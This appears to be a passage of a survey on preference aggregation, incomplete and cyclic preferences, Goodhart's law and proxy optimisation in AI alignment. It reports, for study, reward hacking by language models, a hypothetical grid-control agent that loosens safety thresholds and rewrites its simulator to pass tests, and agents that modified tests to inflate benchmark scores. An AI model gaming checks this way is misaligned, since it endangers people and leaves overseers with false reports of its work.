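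A cycle has no best answer, so training a language model on cyclic preferences requires a different definition of success. Huang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three annotators, this policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Their training method begins with the rewards and gradually adds the cyclic part. With preference models built on Gemma, the resulting language model won 46.8 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, against 40.9 per cent with Bradley–Terry and the usual method. Other AI models judged the comparisons. The new training schedule accounts for part of the gain, since on another benchmark it raised the combined model's win rate from 43 to 44.75 per cent.

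### Principles that rank outcomes in a circle

Better models of what people choose would not help if the principles behind the choices conflict. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that they do, using results from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. The simplest of these results, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, relies on four principles that many people find hard to deny:

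- Some population P, in which everyone is equally and extremely well off, is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living.
- Making everyone in P slightly better off, and adding people whose lives are barely worth living, doesn't make things worse. Call the result Q.
- If Q contains enough of these extra people, a population R of the same size is at least as good as Q, where everyone in R is equally well off and lives slightly better than the extra people do.
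- A population S of the same size as R, in which everyone is equally well off and slightly better off than in R, is better than R.

The lives in S can still be barely worth living, so the principle about P makes P at least as good as S. This gives S ≻ R ≽ Q ≽ P ≽ S, so no complete and transitive ranking satisfies all four principles.

Eckersley thinks this matters for any system that makes high-stakes decisions about lives, such as one that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because the people giving feedback hold the same conflicting principles, and any complete ranking the system produces must violate at least one of them. A designer could reject a principle, as some philosophers do, but Eckersley considers that irresponsible while there is so little agreement about which one to reject.

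He prefers objectives that leave some comparisons open, such as partial rankings, which have preferential gaps. He proves that leaving one comparison in the circle open is never enough. If the ranking kept S ≻ R, R ≽ Q and Q ≽ P, transitivity would put S above P, so P and S couldn't be left unranked. The ranking can therefore fully satisfy at most two of the four principles.

The other kind is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the n principles in the circle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With Arrhenius's four principles, at least one must have a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated.

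When such an objective leaves several options open, Eckersley suggests that the system could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or treat the open options as equal, though he admits that none of these is ideal. Probabilities allow finer rules, such as taking the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and asking for supervision otherwise. But probabilities can also bring cycles back. If a system gives one-third probability to each of the three annotators' rankings, then A is probably better than B, B than C, and C than A. A system that always switched to the probably better of two options would go from C to B to A and back to C, without ever settling.

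Eckersley recognises that a system with an uncertain objective will sometimes violate a principle whatever it does, even if it does nothing. The advantage he claims is that it won't violate the same principle every time. Rodemann and colleagues raise a practical objection to partial rankings. If some of the people whose rankings the system combines do have definite scores in mind, keeping only what everyone agrees on discards information about how strongly those people prefer one thing to another. Rodemann and colleagues suggest collecting evidence of that strength during questioning. This would recover information from people who have such scores, but not from people who are torn.

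### Objectives without a single ranking

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further than Eckersley and doubts that developers should treat preferences as the basic target. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that sometimes they have not decided to put two values on one scale, or do not want to. On this view, learning a reward suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. For other tasks, the paper lists alternatives that can leave options unranked, such as utilities with several components or with a range instead of a single value. For general-purpose assistants, it proposes replacing preferences as the target with standards for what a good assistant does, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

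In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Bryce Goodman starts from Chang's view that options can be on a par. He observes that every application of machine learning reduces its problem to an objective function that outputs one number. Since one number can't represent parity, he concludes that only people can settle such choices, for example by committing to one of several competing definitions of fairness. He is right about single numbers, but the limit on machines is less firm than he suggests, because Dubra and colleagues had already shown that a set of utility functions can represent an agent with incomplete preferences.

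*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) examines how engineers handle multiple objectives. The planning software in a self-driving car typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one weighted sum, with weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. This sum ranks every pair of routes, though nobody claims that the weights are ethically correct. The main alternative is to list the Pareto optimal options, meaning those for which any option better in one respect is worse in another. Researchers have used this method to compare deaths, regional fairness and transport distance under different rules for allocating donated livers, leaving the final choice to policymakers.

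Wang points out that a Pareto list doesn't identify gaps either. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, because only the second includes cake, yet nobody finds that choice hard. The list can also include two options between which a person is indifferent. An agent that relies on weighted sums or Pareto lists therefore can't tell when it faces options that its users would find incommensurable.

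Wang proposes an agent with several reward functions that weigh the objectives slightly differently. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher, and otherwise treats the choice as hard. A small improvement to one option may not make every function rank it higher, so the agent passes the sweetening test. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual exploration and has not built the agent, but it uses the same logic as Dubra and colleagues' representation. The main difficulty is choosing functions that differ enough for the agent to recognize hard choices, but not so much that it treats almost every choice as hard.

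Wang doubts that developers could learn the right range from people's choices. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while deliberating, and the choice looks the same in each case. Offering annotators an "incommensurable" button would help only if they could distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference, and Wang thinks they would need training in the concept to do so.

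Repeated choices can give evidence of a gap in an annotator's preferences, even if the annotator has no special vocabulary to describe it. Suppose A+ is a slightly improved version of A, and the annotator chooses A+ over A 95 per cent of the time but chooses A+ over B no more often than A over B. A general inability to notice small improvements would explain the second result but not the first. The pattern isn't conclusive, because people may find it easier to compare two things that differ in one respect, and so judge A+ against A more accurately than A+ against B. Developers could gather this evidence by asking about the same options repeatedly with small improvements added, but the usual practice of one forced choice per pair doesn't collect it.

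Wang accepts that the proposed agent wouldn't suit every task. People build some machines so that they don't have to make choices themselves, and a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. Replacing the weighted sum with several reward functions would let the car detect that a choice was hard, but it would still have to choose how to steer.

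## Goodhart failures when a ranking is used outside the conditions it was built for, 2018 to 2026

Engineers tune the weights in a self-driving car's objective on test scenarios, but the car applies the resulting ranking to every situation it meets. In situations the tests didn't cover, the ranking may stop matching what people want, even though it is still complete and transitive.

People who follow their own preferences have less of this problem. They mostly choose among a few familiar options, and they can change their minds if a choice starts to look wrong. Four things change when designers turn preferences into a machine's objective:

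- The ranking becomes a proxy. It stands in for someone else's values and can be wrong about them.
- The menu grows. The machine can consider options that nobody had in mind when they built the ranking.
- Optimisation strengthens. A person may settle for something good enough, while a machine can search for the highest score.
- Circumstances shift. The machine keeps using the ranking after the conditions behind it have changed.

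Money pumps and coherence theorems don't protect against Goodhart failures, because they concern whether preferences are consistent with each other, and perfectly consistent preferences can still be the wrong ones. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that an AI system that obeys all the axioms maximises some utility function but could still kill everyone.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

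*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes someone who has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and so keeps only the options that score above some threshold. It distinguishes four ways this can go wrong.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so the options with the highest scores tend to have lucky errors. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same spread, an option that scores 10 is worth only 5 on average. Using an inexact proxy is enough to cause this, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. It is also fairly mild, because in this model a higher score still means a better option on average. *Embedded Agency*, an overview of problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that it is the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian reasoning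 can discount high scores for the expected error. (*Embedded Agency* (2019) follows Manheim and Garrabrant's classification.)

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search for high scores leads to options unlike those on which the proxy was tested. The proxy may have been too simple all along, like a straight line that fits a curve well only over a short range. Or the relationship itself may change, as when wind speed varies with height one way near the ground and another way above the atmospheric boundary layer. A larger menu and stronger optimisation both make this failure more likely, because they bring unusual options within reach. A change in circumstances can cause the same mismatch without any extra search. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

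In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure of learning without improving learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a language model that optimises this reward will write longer answers that are no better. A machine that can take more kinds of action has more ways to change the measure directly.

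Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The machine can be the other agent if training has given it goals that differ from its designers'. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the models in its 2022 experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, and the patterns it measured might not hold for stronger models.

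Several of these failures can occur together. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. Fewer outages indicated a well-run grid only as long as nobody reduced them by loosening those thresholds. Marklund and colleagues compare the example to recent reports of agents that modified tests to improve their benchmark scores.

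### Two scores and a growing menu

A small example with invented numbers shows how filling the gaps in someone's preferences can go wrong as the menu grows. Two scoring functions each measure something the person has good reason to care about, and the person has no exchange rate between them. They prefer one option to another only if both functions score it higher. The designers fill the gaps by giving the first score a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.3:

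| Option | First score | Second score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Q | 9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Q′ | 20 | −10 | 11 |

An agent that maximises the weighted sum chooses Q if only the first three options are available. Once Q′ becomes available, the agent chooses Q′, although Q′ is 15 points worse than the status quo on the second score.

Testing the weights on the original menu might not reveal the problem. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, P scores 6 and Q scores 5.85, so the agent chooses P and the weights look reasonable. But Q′ scores 6.5, and the agent would switch to it as soon as it could. The first weight must exceed about 0.57 for Q to beat P, but only about 0.53 for Q′ to beat P.

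Leaving the gaps open doesn't solve the problem on its own. P beats the status quo on both scores, but no option beats P, Q or Q′ on both, so maximality permits all three. An agent that picked among them at random would choose Q or Q′ two times out of three. To exclude Q and Q′, the designers need a stricter rule that allows a change only if it beats the status quo on both scores, as only P does.

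It is debatable whether choosing Q′ is a failure. As long as both weights are positive, maximality always permits the option with the highest weighted sum, because any option better on both scores would have a higher sum. The completion therefore settles a question the person left open without overriding any of their preferences. They would still have a complaint if they were undecided rather than content with either option, or if they would want to be asked before giving up 15 points of something they value. If the designers checked the two scores only on options between 0 and 10, the scores may also mean little at 20 or −10.

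### Attributes left out of the objective

The designers in that example measured both things the person cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an objective leaves some of them out. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but resources are limited, and a robot maximises a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They reward only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

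Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the optimisation would not have settled.

This isn't necessarily bad for people, because the omitted attributes might matter little or have little room to fall. The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. For every utility level u, the states that the resources allow and that people value at u or more must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. The compactness condition holds if and only if, for every u and every proxy that omits an attribute,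 optimisation eventually brings people's utility down to u or lower whenever an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under some technical conditions, diminishing returns are sufficient for compactness.

Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. He considers a world with two attributes, such as happiness and beauty. Neither can be negative, true utility is their sum, and the resource limit is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, because only 2 units of beauty can be lost. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee harm. It is also too strong, because it rules out every utility function that limits how bad things can get, and proxies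 can fail under those too.

Neth's own condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. Starting from 3 of each satisfies this, but starting from 2 of each does not. When the condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible states keep some omitted attribute above its minimum. When it holds, the robot misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present. Neither result shows how soon the harm begins, since both concern where optimisation ends up.

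Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than the present, and Neth notes that the ordering of states need not be complete. A person may be unable to rank happiness against beauty in most cases and still be sure that a world with no beauty would be worse than this one. So proxies can do definite harm to people whose preferences are incomplete.

### One error in the ranking

An objective can also be disastrous when it is right about almost everything. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a finite number of states, which people value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a fraction β of the states. They call the agent's values catastrophic if the expected value to people falls to that of the worst state as the agent's power to optimise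 grows without limit, whatever its starting point and method of optimising.

Suppose people value some states more than others but consider none perfect. Cross and colleagues prove that agents with catastrophic values can then pass the test if and only if β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states. One error is therefore enough. The proof gives a state that people like least a value of 1 in the agent's ranking.

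In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The trains crash if both of them turn.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Both sets of values give a complete and transitive ranking, and they agree about every pair of states that doesn't include the crash. The harm depends on how strongly the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues describe one type of optimiser that multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(kv), where v is the agent's value for the state and k is its optimising power, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four states start out equally likely, the formula gives these results:

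| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | almost 0 |

An agent with the correct values would achieve 0.87 at k = 10. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and training would have to get every one right to rule out catastrophic values. Training has more leeway if people consider some states perfect, because catastrophic values must then also be wrong about all of those states. If people considered one of four states perfect, catastrophic values would require two errors.

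Cross and colleagues also consider agents whose objectives include all the right attributes but trade them off differently from people. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The 0.7 and 0.3 weights caused a similar problem. However, the theorem assumes that people have a correct exchange rate that the agent gets wrong, and the person with two scores has none.

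These theorems show that catastrophic objectives can pass a test, not that training is likely to produce them. A catastrophic objective has to be wrong in a particular place, and Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with people if the test is strict. Estimating the risk requires knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values, which they leave open. Their finite test is also harsher than it needs to be, because it counts any difference in value as an error, however small. But tolerating small differences doesn't remove the danger. In a version with infinitely many states, they prove that some catastrophic objective always passes, because the agent can greatly overvalue the worst state and its close neighbours while being nearly right everywhere else.

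### When Goodhart's law is mild and when it is severe

Some researchers have tried to predict how badly a proxy will fail from the statistics of its errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguished a weak version of the law, in which optimising the proxy too far is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four outcomes as the threshold for the proxy rises:

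| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation disappears, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The benign outcome occurs when the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. If the two are independent, with variances of 2 and 1, the expected value of the goal among options that pass a high threshold is about two-thirds of that threshold. The goal keeps rising with the proxy, but among options that pass a very high threshold, the remaining differences in score are little help in identifying the best one. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that correlation between the goal and the error doesn't change this basic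 pattern.

Their example of the strong outcome combines a goal that rarely takes extreme values with an error that often does, so a very high score almost always comes from a large error. They also assume that large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, so selecting for high scores selects for bad outcomes. In one version of the example, each doubling of the threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to about a quarter. When they made extreme errors rarer, the goal fell faster, because an error of a given size accompanied a lower value of the goal. To predict the harm, designers would therefore need to know both how often large errors occur and whether they accompany bad outcomes.

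*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured a weak Goodhart failure in a model trained on legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The model's answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The failure was weak because optimizing the proxy did not make the true reward worse.

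Marklund and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion by asking how much information an objective must contain to be safe. They assume that the values of different outcomes are independent of one another and of which outcomes the agent can achieve. A safe objective then needs at least D/p bits of information about people's values, where D grows as safe outcomes get rarer, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. They expect this requirement to be prohibitive, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because fully describing one outcome might take terabytes and an objective must cover many outcomes in case some are impossible.

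That estimate depends heavily on the inputs. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and an agent with an arbitrary objective would score around 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. Even if p is one in a million, the bound is then 2.3 million bits, about the size of a small photograph. The bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. The independence assumption also makes the problem harder than it is for real values, because similar outcomes usually have similar value and people can teach by example. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, but they still assume that one group reveals nothing about another.

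### From training to deployment

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that developers collect feedback on one range of answers, but the language model optimised on that feedback then produces a different range. A reward model that ranked the original answers well may be unreliable on the new ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the ordering given by the true reward. Early in training, a high reward goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

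Maier, Maier and David (2025) emphasise in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers train on a finite sample of situations, which many different objectives and behaviours fit equally well. A vision model that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs, for instance, may fail on unusual backgrounds in deployment because it has come to associate foliage with insects. A better objective wouldn't prevent such errors, since a model can fail to learn even a perfect one.

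Maier and colleagues argue that, without a mathematical description of these errors, nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will turn them into serious failures. They therefore call for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. They also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default, because milder outcomes require narrow conditions. This second claim is weaker, because the strong outcome in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example also needs special conditions, and they leave the question of how often extreme errors occur in practice to future research. Even if the default is mild, not knowing how much optimisation would cause serious failures is a reason for caution.

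### Whether completeness is to blame

Most of these failures involve complete rankings, but completeness doesn't cause them by itself. A complete ranking that matched people's values everywhere would be safe to optimise, even with many options and in unfamiliar circumstances. The railway agent goes wrong because it ranks the crash at the top, and an equally complete ranking with the crash at the bottom would have been safe.

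An incomplete ranking can be just as wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first proof also works for an agent with a set of utility functions, if the functions all cover the same attributes and increase with each one. Lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise a covered one increases every function's score, so the agent strictly prefers the change. Under maximality, the agent can therefore choose only states in which every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Requiring both scores to improve on the status quo doesn't help either. P passes that test, but it would be a terrible choice if it destroyed something that neither score measures. Neth likewise warns that every proxy in a set can miss what nobody can measure.

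Completeness does contribute to these failures when people's values have gaps. No complete ranking can then be correct. Designers who insist on one must add preferences that nobody holds, and data from forced comparisons don't show which ones they added. The added preferences may be harmless among familiar options but matter a great deal among new ones, as the 0.55 weight did. A complete objective also gives the agent no cue to stop and ask before it chooses Q′.

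### Objectives that go in circles

Dropping transitivity also causes losses. Suppose an agent's objective ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, so that there is no best option. If the agent compares the options two at a time and keeps the winner, the last option compared always wins. For example, if it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C, but if it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. Anyone who controls the order of offers therefore controls the result, even without charging the fees that a money pump relies on.

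The agent can also end up with something that everyone considers worse than what it started with. Suppose three annotators rank four answers, from best to worst, as BADC, ADCB and CBAD. The agent starts with A and adopts any new answer that a majority prefers to its current one. If the new answers arrive in the order B, C, D, it adopts each by two votes to one. It finishes with D, although all three annotators prefer A to D.

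Giving each answer a single reward prevents this. If the annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model orders the answers by the number of comparisons they win, which gives A, B, C, D. A system that maximises this reward stays with A. The reward contradicts three of the six majorities, including the one that prefers B to A, but avoiding D seems worth that. But if the system moved only to options it strictly preferred, acyclic preferences would be enough to prevent the loss, and they don't require it to rank every pair.

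Adding options can reveal a preference cycle that testing missed. If an agent with cyclic preferences over A, B and C has only chosen between A and B, it looks exactly like one with a consistent ranking. The cycle appears when C becomes available, which may be after deployment.

### What it costs to optimise less

Switching a robot off at once avoids Goodhart failures but gains nothing. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can't guarantee themselves a better result if the robot might pursue its proxy in the most wasteful way possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get better results by changing the model. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, a suitable proxy matches people's values. If the robot is merely not wasteful, people can reward whatever matters most at the moment and replace the proxy before it stops working. If the robot preserves the omitted attributes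 and people also keep updating the proxy, it can reach the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires people to measure the attributes they left out because they couldn't measure them. He prefers stopping the robot whenever things start to get worse. That requires less knowledge, but the harm may appear late, and the robot has to let people switch it off.

Other proposals limit the search itself. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that takes a range of ordinary actions and picks at random from those with the highest scores, such as the top 10 per cent. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the idea, gives the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market even if this causes a crash. A 10 per cent quantilizer takes any given action at most ten times as often as an agent that picks from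 the whole range at random. If one ordinary action in 1,000 is disastrous, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most 1 per cent, even if its objective ranks all the disasters at the top.

This protection depends on disasters being rare among the ordinary actions. At the railway junction, one setting in four causes a crash, so a quantilizer that picked from the top half would cause a crash half the time. Quantilizing also doesn't help much when an objective consistently puts too much weight on one thing. If the status quo, P, Q and Q′ were equally common, the top half under the 0.7 and 0.3 weights would be Q and Q′. Someone also has to supply a range of actions that remains safe in new circumstances. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers as a possible solution, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says their benefits are unlikely to outweigh their drawbacks,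 because they restrict all of an agent's planning, including where its objective is right.

Marklund and colleagues are more optimistic about moderate optimisation. They prove that, however little information an objective is allowed to contain, some objective within that limit, at some level of optimisation, does better than an agent that knows nothing. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, holds as long as some of the best policies available without any information turn out better than others. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find that level of optimisation, and Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can find it in advance.

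Designers can also postpone the ranking. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans 2026) compares building preferences into training with training a model only to predict and applying preferences afterwards. Suppose missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor should then act whenever the predicted probability is 10 per cent or more. If the two errors become equally bad, the threshold moves to 50 per cent and the prediction-only model needs no retraining. A model trained with the original weighting may no longer distinguish between cases on either side of the new threshold. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, keeping preferences out of training is at least as good for every expected-utility decision, so it suits objectives that may change. Building them in can be better when users find it hard to apply the right threshold. Both methods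 require someone to say how much worse one error is than the other, which a person whose preferences are incomplete on that comparison cannot do.

Requiring every score to improve on the status quo avoids that demand but often leads to inaction. If the status quo scores 5 on both measures, the rule excludes an option that scores 20 and 4.9. The rule also becomes more restrictive as scores are added. If each score independently had an even chance of improving, a quarter of all changes would pass with two scores, but only about one in 1,000 with ten. With that many scores, an agent that follows the rule will nearly always leave things as they are, even when doing nothing is dangerous.

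## Whether an agent with preferential gaps must lose something it values, 2019 to 2024

An agent that accepts a change only when none of its scores gets worse will often do nothing, but no series of trades can lower any of its scores. In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth concluded from this that an agent can have preferential gaps without losing anything it values, and in 2023 he decided he had been wrong. Replies to his 2023 argument showed that such an agent can avoid sure losses, but it is less clear that it can do so and still behave differently from an agent with a complete ranking.

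### A committee with vetoes

The agent in Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to either. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Wentworth distinguishes this from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free.

A committee of two would behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushrooms, and either could veto a swap. A swap goes through only if neither member loses by it, so no series of swaps can leave them worse off, and nobody can pump money out of them. The money pump for preferential gaps takes an agent from A to B and then to a worse version of A, but here one member would veto the first swap. Committees of this kind can represent any strict preferences over finitely many options, provided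 that the preferences are transitive and contain no cycle, though some preferences need more than two members.

Wentworth was mainly interested in financial markets. Traders accept only swaps they don't expect to lose by, so a market is hard to exploit. But it has no preference between two ways of dividing wealth among its traders, because they will never simply give each other their money. A market can therefore be efficient without maximising any single utility function, and Wentworth suspected that the same was true of people. His account left out uncertainty, and this omission caused problems.

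### The pizza contract

Another AI researcher, Nate Soares, persuaded Wentworth that traders can do more than swap goods. They can also sign contracts about future swaps, and Soares argued that these contracts would fill the gaps in the market's preferences. (Soares reconstructs an earlier conversation between them in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.) Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, worked the idea out with themselves as the committee. John and David have to share a pizza, and these are their utilities:

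| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to replace their pizza with another, and either of them can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Before the offers arrive, they could agree that John will stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David will stop vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If the resulting changes in probability balance, anchovy stays as likely as before and probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Moving 0.1 of probability gains David 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1 and John 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1.

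The two changes won't usually balance by themselves, so Wentworth and Lorell make the contract random. Suppose John and David start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. If John alone gave up his veto, he would lose 0.064 on average and David would gain 0.104. To keep anchovy as likely as before, David has to give up his own veto with probability 7/9, which they settle by a random draw when they sign. The final chances are then:

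| Topping | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Each of them gains 0.048. The contract also gives the committee a complete ranking. If David gives up his veto, the order is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, and cheese. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy tie for second.

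The argument applies to any agent that prefers one option to another and has a preferential gap between each of them and a third. The sweetening test checks for this pattern, and here mushroom corresponds to the egg, pepperoni to the egg with a dollar, and anchovy to the album. Suppose the agent adds a preference for anchovy over mushroom with one probability and a preference for pepperoni over anchovy with another. Raising the first probability makes anchovy more common and raising the second makes it less common, so some combination of the two leaves it as common as before.

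Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has a reason to keep signing such contracts until the pattern has disappeared. Its options then fall into tiers. The agent prefers everything in a higher tier to everything in a lower one, so the tier's number serves as a utility. Two options in the same tier may still have a gap between them, which they count as a tie. One critic found this hard to accept for a group of two people, neither of whom would die to save the other. The group has no preference about which of them survives, but it is odd to call the two outcomes tied.

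### What the contract takes for granted

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list several of its weak points. The argument requires some chance that the relevant offers will be made. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni to people holding anchovy, John has no reason to allow a trade for anchovy. Irreversible choices can have the same effect, because they rule out the later swap meant to compensate the loser.

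John and David must also agree about how likely the offers are. If John thinks pepperoni offers are less likely than David does, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they might then be able to bet on their disagreement. Critics added that arranging contracts takes resources, and that people who hide information from each other sometimes fail to make a bargain that would benefit both.

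A stranger assumption is that the members are far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade. They accept or refuse each pizza without considering what they could later trade it for. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that this is inconsistent in a single agent. It makes more sense if a designer, evolution or a training process chooses the preferences in advance and the agent then acts on them. Wentworth and Lorell expect that a version with far-sighted members would also work, but it would have to value a mushroom pizza partly by what the pizza could later be traded for, which changes as time runs out.

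### Never settling for less than a refused offer

In his 2023 review of the coherence theorems, Thornley had already suggested that an agent with preferential gaps could protect itself by never choosing an option it considers strictly worse than one it has turned down.

In the money pump for gaps, an agent that swaps A for B has turned down A. It strictly prefers A to A−, so under the policy, it keeps B when it could swap B for A−. The agent has no preference between B and A−, so keeping B doesn't conflict with its preferences.

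Thornley argues that this holds generally, given three assumptions. The agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can work out what it would do at later stages. The outline of the proof is as follows:

1. Suppose the agent turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C. Since it knew what was coming, at least one of B and C is not worse than A by its own standards. Otherwise it would have taken A.
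2. Suppose the policy now forces it to act against a preference. For example, the policy forbids B because A ≻ B, which leaves C, but the agent prefers B to C.
3. Then A ≻ B and B ≻ C, so transitivity gives A ≻ C. Both B and C are worse than A, which contradicts the first step.

Thornley's proof requires transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, could reasonably turn down A in the hope of getting C. The policy would then forbid B and make the agent take C, although it prefers B. Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than transitivity, allows such preferences, so the proof doesn't cover agents that satisfy only that condition.

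Thornley slightly overstates the case in saying that the policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness. In Gustafsson's forcing pump, an agent pays a dollar to keep an egg that it could have kept for free by refusing four offers. Under the policy, the agent is no longer forced to pay, because it knows that it won't later pay two dollars for the egg or one dollar for an album it could have had for free. But at the first offer it hasn't turned anything down yet, so the policy still allows it to pay.

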